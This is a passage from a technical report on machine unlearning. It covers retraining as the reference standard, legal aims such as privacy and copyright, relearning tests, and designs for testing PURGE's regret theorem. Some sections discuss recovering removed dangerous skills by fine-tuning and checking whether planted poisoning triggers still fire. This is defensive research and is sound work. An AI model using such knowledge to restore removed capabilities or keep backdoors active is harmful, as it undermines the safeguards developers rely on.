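Yong and colleagues made that comparison with their ten retrained classifiers and added a relearning test. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.78 to 0.84, and all seven unlearning methods scored below this range. They then fine-tuned some of the models on five images of the forgotten class, aiming for 90% accuracy on its test images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 passes over the five images. SSD took 25 to 35 passes, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. Amnesiac's features were much further from the retrained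 models' than SSD's or POUR-D's were, but it didn't recover the class in any of three runs. An internal mismatch can therefore reflect extra damage as well as hidden knowledge.

Before the relearning test, SSD and a retrained control had similar accuracy on retained images, 97.4% and 98.7%. After relearning the class, the SSD models scored 79% to 83% on retained test images, while the retrained models scored only 36% to 58%. Models with similar retained accuracy can therefore respond very differently to later training, so a guarantee based on comparing their outputs at release doesn't cover a model after customers fine-tune it.

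### What retraining achieves for privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people call unlearning. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data, and suppression stops a model from producing particular content. Retraining achieves removal, but whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the unlearning.

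Retraining comes closest to being a sufficient standard when the goal is privacy. If a person objects that a developer used her records without consent, training a model without those records resolves the objection, even if the model performs worse. The model may still infer things about her from other people's data, but that need not be a violation if they consented. Researchers often assume that the EU's right to erasure covers trained models as well as databases, but Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute this. The time retraining takes is another obstacle. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, and the main training run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model alone took about 56 days.

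Retraining does less for a person whose concern is what the model reveals. A retrained model given her age and address might still infer her health from the records of similar people. Suppression suits this complaint better, and there is a legal precedent for it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of its European search listings without requiring it to delete the underlying data. Exact removal can even make deleted data easier to recover. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that someone with access to the models from before and after a removal can recover more of the deleted data than from the earlier model alone. An unlearned model that closely matched the retrained one could carry the same risk.

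In US copyright law, much depends on whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and retraining a model without that work doesn't guarantee that its outputs won't be. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's own photographs of the character. To keep Spiderman out of a model's outputs, developers could go further and delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the model would lose far more than Spiderman, including the ability to produce lawful parodies.

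A retrained model is weak evidence for either side in an infringement case. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, so a developer could retrain without the plaintiff's work and show that the model still produces the disputed output. Bogen and colleagues consider this reasoning wrong because copies and adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. In the running example, the reviews that quote the novelist would be enough to undermine the developer's argument. The plaintiff could argue the opposite, that the output changed when her work was left out, but two training runs on identical data can also give different outputs. Yu and colleagues found that the order of the training stages can affect the result of unlearning too.

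For dangerous knowledge, even choosing the forget set is hard. A developer can leave out the structure of the smallpox virus, but Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from a school chemistry course. Deleting school chemistry would be absurd. Users can also put the missing information into the prompt, and a model that reasons well may then use it as effectively as if it had never been removed. Whether an answer is dangerous also depends partly on what the user already knows, which developers can't control by changing the training data.

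One clear advantage of leaving data out is that the effect lasts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, lowered scores on a multiple-choice version more than filtering did, but filtering held up much better when someone fine-tuned the model to restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises later work in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing other safeguards. It also cites Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to the 1.8 billion parameters they tested.

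These results support retraining as a method more than as a target for unlearned models to match. A company that wants a model without a dangerous skill gains nothing by matching a retrained model that learned the skill from textbooks left in its data. It also doesn't want to match one that is bad at ordinary microbiology because the data filter was too broad. The company has to set its own maximum for the dangerous skill and its own minimum for performance in neighbouring subjects, then test the model against both.

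## What experiments would test the theorem and the standard?

Experiments on models small enough to pretrain dozens of times could refute PURGE's regret theorem, because the theorem sets no minimum model size. They could not confirm it for a frontier model, since small and large models sometimes respond to the same unlearning method in opposite ways. A separate experiment could test the standard by checking whether models closer to the retrained one better achieve what the person requesting deletion wanted.

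### Rules for reporting a comparison

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No propose that developers who claim to have unlearned something should name a reference model and its provenance, measure the unlearned model's distance from it, and report utility relative to it. Ideally, the reference is a model trained on the retain set with the same settings. Developers who can't train one may retrain only the stage in which the forget set appeared, run a retraining study on smaller models, or use the strongest checkpoint from before training on the forget set began, but they should state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate.

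This caveat matters most for the checkpoint. If the novelist's essays appeared only in the last tenth of training, a checkpoint saved just before then would not have been trained on them, but it would also have missed a tenth of the retain set. Developers also often lower the learning rate at the end of training, which usually reduces the loss. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for instance, lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 updates. The checkpoint would therefore do worse on retained tasks than a true retrained model, and an unlearned model with real damage could seem undamaged by comparison.

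To measure distances, the paper suggests comparing output probabilities, running two-sample tests and membership inference attacks, and trying paraphrased and hostile prompts. It also asks for tests of derived capabilities. If the forget set contained worked mathematics solutions, the researcher would test the model on new problems and check whether a little fine-tuning brings the skill back. If it contained poisoned documents, she would measure how often the planted trigger still works. She would also need to compare each result with the reference model's. The rules don't specify how small a distance has to be or how many test questions are enough.

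### A do-nothing control in practice

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, tested whether the usual scores show how close a model is to a retrained one, using vision-language models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned each original model on 1,000 questions and each retrained reference on the 900 that remained after removing a forget set of 100. They then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, mostly with three seeds, across five combinations of model and benchmark, producing 234 unlearned models.

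They scored each unlearned model by

D = |forget accuracy − reference's forget accuracy| + |retain accuracy − reference's retain accuracy|.

For LLaVA on the MMBench benchmark, the original scored 0.99 on the forget set and 0.95 on the retain set, and the reference scored 0.81 and 0.96. The original's D is therefore 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, and an unlearned model needs a lower D to improve on the original.

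Of the 234 models, 64 had collapsed (retain accuracy below 0.70). D was smaller than the original model's in 132 of the other 170. But when Khan and colleagues compared internal activations on the forget set, 159 of the 170 were farther from the reference than the original was. So whether unlearning beat doing nothing depended on the measure. The activation result is harder to interpret because every method adds further training, which could move a model away from both the original and the reference. The experiment also had only one reference per combination, so it doesn't show how far apart two retrained models would be.

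The common practice of treating lower forget accuracy as better worked only for mild updates. Among the 170 healthy models, lower forget accuracy tended to go with a smaller D (rank correlation 0.47). Among the collapsed models, lower forget accuracy went with a larger D in every setting, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. A membership inference score had a correlation of −0.14 with D, with a 95% interval that included zero.

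Before unlearning anything, Khan and colleagues checked three parts of the experiment:

- **The data.** The original model must beat the reference on the forget set by at least 0.15, their retain accuracies must be within 0.03 of each other, and no forgotten question may have a copy in the retain set. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split left copies of about half the forgotten questions in the retain set.
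- **The scoring.** When they removed the answer options from the prompt, a lenient scorer gave an untrained model 0.87 for the right letters and 0.84 for wrong ones.
- **The code.** The correct training code raised accuracy on the forget set by 0.31 more than on other questions. Computing the loss over the whole sequence, a plausible bug, changed that to −0.04, and the run still finished without an error.

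The 0.03 limit on retain accuracy makes sense for a study of forgetting, but it excludes every case in which retraining substantially changes retained performance, and a test of PURGE's theorem needs those cases.

### The invitation is still open

A search of preprints found no test of the theorem as of early December 2026. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a follow-up that shares three of its four authors with the PURGE paper, trains no reference model. It compares new rewards with the original one on 20 RWKU targets, and its own theorem is about how fast different rewards produce forgetting.

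A test of retained performance can miss nearly all of the damage from unlearning if it leaves out material close to the target. With PURGE's original reward, the scores for general ability, reasoning, truthfulness and factuality stayed within 0.03 of the original model's, but the fill-in-the-blank score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.604 to 0.458.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* comes from a separate group and also has no retrained model. Its runs used a constant learning rate and at most 150 updates, so they don't follow the theorem's schedule either.

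### A design for testing the theorem

No published work describes the following experiment. It combines the paired pretraining runs of Wei and colleagues with the checks of Khan and colleagues and the reporting rules in *Position*.

On TOFU, an unlearning run that leaves the model unchanged satisfies the bound, because the original model is already as good as the retrained one. The experiment therefore needs a forget set that harms the model, such as documents giving wrong answers to questions that the retain set answers correctly. It should also include a neutral set of invented biographies, to measure ordinary damage, and a helpful set of worked reasoning problems, to test whether the unlearned model keeps a skill that the retrained model lacks. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that replacing 0.09% of the training data with such problems significantly improved performance on them.

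**Pretraining.** For each of ten seeds, she trains one model on the retain set alone and three originals, each on the retain set plus one of the forget sets. All four start from the same weights and see the shared documents in the same order. She repeats this at three sizes, 150 million, 500 million and one billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. One run takes about 2, 21 or 83 hours on an H100, depending on model size, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. All 120 runs take about 4,250 chip-hours, or $8,500 at $2 an hour. The unlearning runs may well cost more, because the model has to write answers at every update.

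Before unlearning, she confirms that each original model has learned its forget set and that the scorer can tell right answers from wrong ones. For the harmful set, she reverses Khan and colleagues' condition on retained performance, so the original must be worse than the retrained model by a clear margin, say 0.05. She also runs exact mirror descent with a retained loss on a small table of probabilities, where the bound provably holds, so a violation would mean a bug in her code.

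Each retained question has a one-token answer, and the loss is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. This loss is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex, and no entry of its gradient exceeds 1 in magnitude. With one-token answers, divergence per token and divergence per answer are also the same. Small models should be able to answer some of these questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 179-million-parameter model could answer some questions about invented entities from its training data, though less accurately than the larger models.

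If the algorithm resets the reference at every update, PURGE's β acts as the inverse of the step size, 1/η_t, so the schedule η0/√t with η0 = 1 means setting β to √t. β then grows from 1 at the first update to 100 at the 10,000th. Because the PURGE paper assumes that β is constant, the researcher repeats the runs with a fixed β and an optimiser learning rate that falls as 1/√t.

She then compares four treatments of each original model:

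| Treatment | What it is for |
|---|---|
| PURGE as published | Tests the theorem as Zaradoukas and colleagues apply it |
| PURGE with the retained loss added | Tests the theorem with the task loss that its proof assumes |
| Further training on retained data only | Should reduce the retained gap without targeting the forget set |
| No change | Do-nothing control |

The questions that supply the added retained loss must be different from the ones used for testing.

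**Measurements.** She records the average regret after 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 updates. One run provides all four values, since the schedule doesn't depend on when training stops. For each saved model, she also calculates KL(π_r‖π_t) on every retained question and averages the results. K is the largest average up to that point. She reports the last model's gap separately because a developer would release that model.

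She should also log how often the answers in a group earn different rewards. Balbastre and colleagues found that their larger models often showed almost no such variation unless they first trained the models to produce other kinds of answers. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 didn't help in their pilot runs. When all the answers in every group earn the same reward, the model barely changes, so the run unintentionally becomes a do-nothing control.

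### Which results would count

If η0 = 1 and gradient entries are no larger than 1, the corrected theorem bounds the average regret by (K + 1)/√T. The table shows this bound for K = 1 beside two invented outcomes for the harmful forget set.

| Updates (T) | Bound | Outcome A: average regret | Outcome B: average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
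| 4,000 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 16,000 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Outcome B refutes the bound. The regret is already well above the limit at 4,000 updates, and one violation is enough if the whole confidence interval lies above the limit. A larger constant would still fit the run, but that is a weak defence of the bound when the regret stays level while T increases 64-fold.

Outcome A supports the bound, provided that the model has also forgotten the target. The first two rows add little support, because the do-nothing control has a regret of 0.050 and satisfies the bound there too. The control fails only when T exceeds ((K + 1)/g)², where g is the starting gap. With g = 0.05, this means more than 1,600 updates for K = 1 and more than 48,400 for K = 10. If K turned out to be 10, a run of 16,000 updates could not distinguish PURGE from an unchanged model, and the researcher would need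 a longer run or a more harmful forget set.

Comparing the treatments shows why the bound fails, if it does. If PURGE violates the bound and the version with a retained loss satisfies it, the missing task loss is the likely cause. If both violate it, the fault probably lies in treating GRPO updates to a network as exact mirror descent steps. PURGE's reward contains no information about retained tasks, so PURGE will most likely stay near its starting gap or do worse, while the version with a retained loss improves. If PURGE alone closed the gap in all ten seeds, that would be a discovery about neural networks that the published proof would not explain.

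### How many test questions and seeds

The gaps in question may be small. In the TOFU results of Zaradoukas and colleagues, the original model's utility is 0.0083 above the reference's. Suppose a researcher wants to resolve a gap of that size between two average scores. By the Hoeffding margin in the PURGE paper, each average may be off by B, so 2B must be no more than 0.0083. At 95% confidence,

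N = ln(4/0.05)/(2B²) = 4.38/(2 × 0.00415²) ≈ 127,000 test examples.

TOFU has 4,000 questions in total.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many questions because it allows for the worst case, in which scores vary as much as possible. The researcher can use far fewer by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference in score on each one. If answers are marked right or wrong, that difference is zero whenever the models agree, and two models with nearly identical training agree on most questions. The variance of the difference is then about equal to the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

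| Method | Questions for a margin of 0.0083 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each model's average separately | 127,000 |
| Hoeffding, differences on the same questions | 107,000 |
| Normal approximation, different questions for each model, both 60% accurate | 27,000 per model |
| Normal approximation, same questions, one model right on 10% | 5,600 |
| Normal approximation, same questions, one model right on 5% | 2,800 |

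Pairing saves little under Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the measured variance. The last three rows are good approximations at these sample sizes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0083, she needs about twice as many questions as those rows show.

Asking more questions doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. Lu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.009 between retrained models. With that much variation, she needs about ten models of each kind to estimate the average gap to within 0.0083. Matching the seeds and the document order may reduce that number. When Bordt and Pawelczyk kept the order the same, the training losses of their two models rose and fell together.

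A claim that two models are equally good also needs a tolerance. Suppose the measured gap is 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.011. The gap is not statistically significant, but it could be larger than 0.01, so a researcher with a tolerance of 0.01 has not shown equivalence. With four times as many questions, the interval might run from 0.0005 to 0.0075, which would make the gap significant but show that the models are equivalent within the tolerance. A researcher who treated a non-significant gap as proof of equivalence could most easily get that result by testing very few questions.

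The experimenter has to fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because any gap would pass if the tolerance were set wide enough afterwards. Khan and colleagues followed this rule with their memorisation check. One combination reached a difference of 0.14 against a threshold of 0.15, and they left it out instead of lowering the threshold. The tolerance should also be smaller than the gap between the original and the retrained model, so that the do-nothing control, which leaves the original model unchanged, fails. The theorem needs only a one-sided test, where the upper end of the interval stays below the limit, but a claim to match the retrained model needs both ends within the tolerance.

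### A design for testing the standard

The models from the first experiment can also help test whether retraining is the right standard. This design is also this report's own rather than a published proposal. The researcher produces many unlearned models, using different methods and strengths. She measures how close each one is to the retrained model, along with rival measures such as closeness to the original model or accuracy on the forget set. She then measures the outcome the deletion was supposed to achieve and checks which measure predicted it best.

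| Purpose of the deletion | Outcome to measure | Rival to closeness to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a private fact from users | How often determined attackers extract it | Refusal rate on ordinary questions |
| Avoid copying a protected work | How often blind readers judge outputs too similar | Longest run of copied words |
| Remove a dangerous skill | The skill after a fixed amount of fine-tuning | The skill before fine-tuning |
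| Undo poisoned data | How often the trigger still works | Accuracy on the poisoned examples |
| Keep the model useful | Users' blind ratings on unrelated tasks | Closeness to the original model |

If the purpose of unlearning is to respect a refusal of consent, or to give up the benefit of unlicensed data, the goal is for the data to have no influence on the model. Retraining without the data defines that goal, so no experiment can show that another measure predicts it better than closeness to a retrained model does. The experiment can only compare ways of measuring that closeness.

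For the purposes in the table, a useful first step is to measure the outcome on the retrained models. If they still recite protected passages that the retain set quotes, an unlearned model that recites about as many will score better on closeness than one that recites none, even though the copyright holder would prefer the one that recites none. With poisoned data, the retrained models should almost never respond to the trigger, so closeness to them is much more likely to predict success.

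The distance must not include the outcome. D includes forget accuracy, for example, so part of any correlation between D and forget accuracy is built in. The researcher should treat each distance as a separate candidate, because the distance in scores and the distance in activations disagreed for most healthy models in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

Their recovery test shows why the outcome has to be measured separately. They trained LLaVA on questions with shuffled answer options, so that it learned the content of the answer and not just its position. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they reordered the options in the forgotten questions that an unlearned model got wrong. The unlearned models then answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained reference. Accuracy on the original questions could not have revealed that knowledge.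 On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so the problem doesn't arise on every benchmark.

Comparing predictors requires many unlearned models. Runs that use the same method and learning rate but different seeds are not independent, which leaves 18 configurations in each of Khan and colleagues' larger settings. With 18 independent models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.04 to 0.78, too wide to choose between two reasonable measures. With 100 models, it is 0.34 to 0.63. The researcher should also leave out one method at a time and check that the best measure predicts the omitted method's results, because a measure might only separate gentle methods from destructive ones.

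### Extrapolating to a frontier model

Zaradoukas and colleagues state the theorem for any policy trained under their assumptions, so a violation of the bound in a small model would refute it without extrapolation to larger models. A result in PURGE's favour would apply to a frontier model only if the method behaved the same way at both sizes. Balbastre and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because answers to held-out questions depended heavily on model size after the warm-up and with the reward based on PURGE's forbidden terms.

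| Parameters | Answers that refuse or avoid the topic (median) | Answers that leak information about the target (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 98% | 3% |
| 1.5 billion | 99% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 73% | 33% |
| 7 billion | 18% | 50% |

The two smaller models learned to avoid the topic, while the largest, with 7 billion parameters, usually answered and often leaked. Each target had only one training seed, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted the wrong behaviour for the largest. Zaradoukas and colleagues report that PURGE left utility largely unchanged in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the largest model in the table.

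The gap between the original and retrained models can also change with model size. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the effects of altered training data generally grew with model size, and training on reasoning problems produced a reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Retraining without the same forget set could therefore lower retained performance in a larger model that had learned a skill from it, but leave retained performance unchanged in a 179-million-parameter model.

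The researcher can test extrapolation by predicting the result for a larger model before training it. She would fit a trend to the models with 150 million, 500 million and one billion parameters, publish a predicted gap with an interval for seven billion parameters, and then pretrain the pair at that size. The pair would cost $70,000, based on the $35,000 per run reported for models of about that size. If the prediction were wrong, the trend couldn't be trusted.

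Even after a correct prediction, a developer who applies the trend to a frontier model must assume that no new ability appears between seven billion parameters and the frontier, and that K stays small enough for the bound to be useful. She must also assume that instruction tuning and safety training, which the small models lacked, don't change how the model responds to unlearning. Yu and colleagues' experiments with different training orders are a reason to doubt that last assumption.
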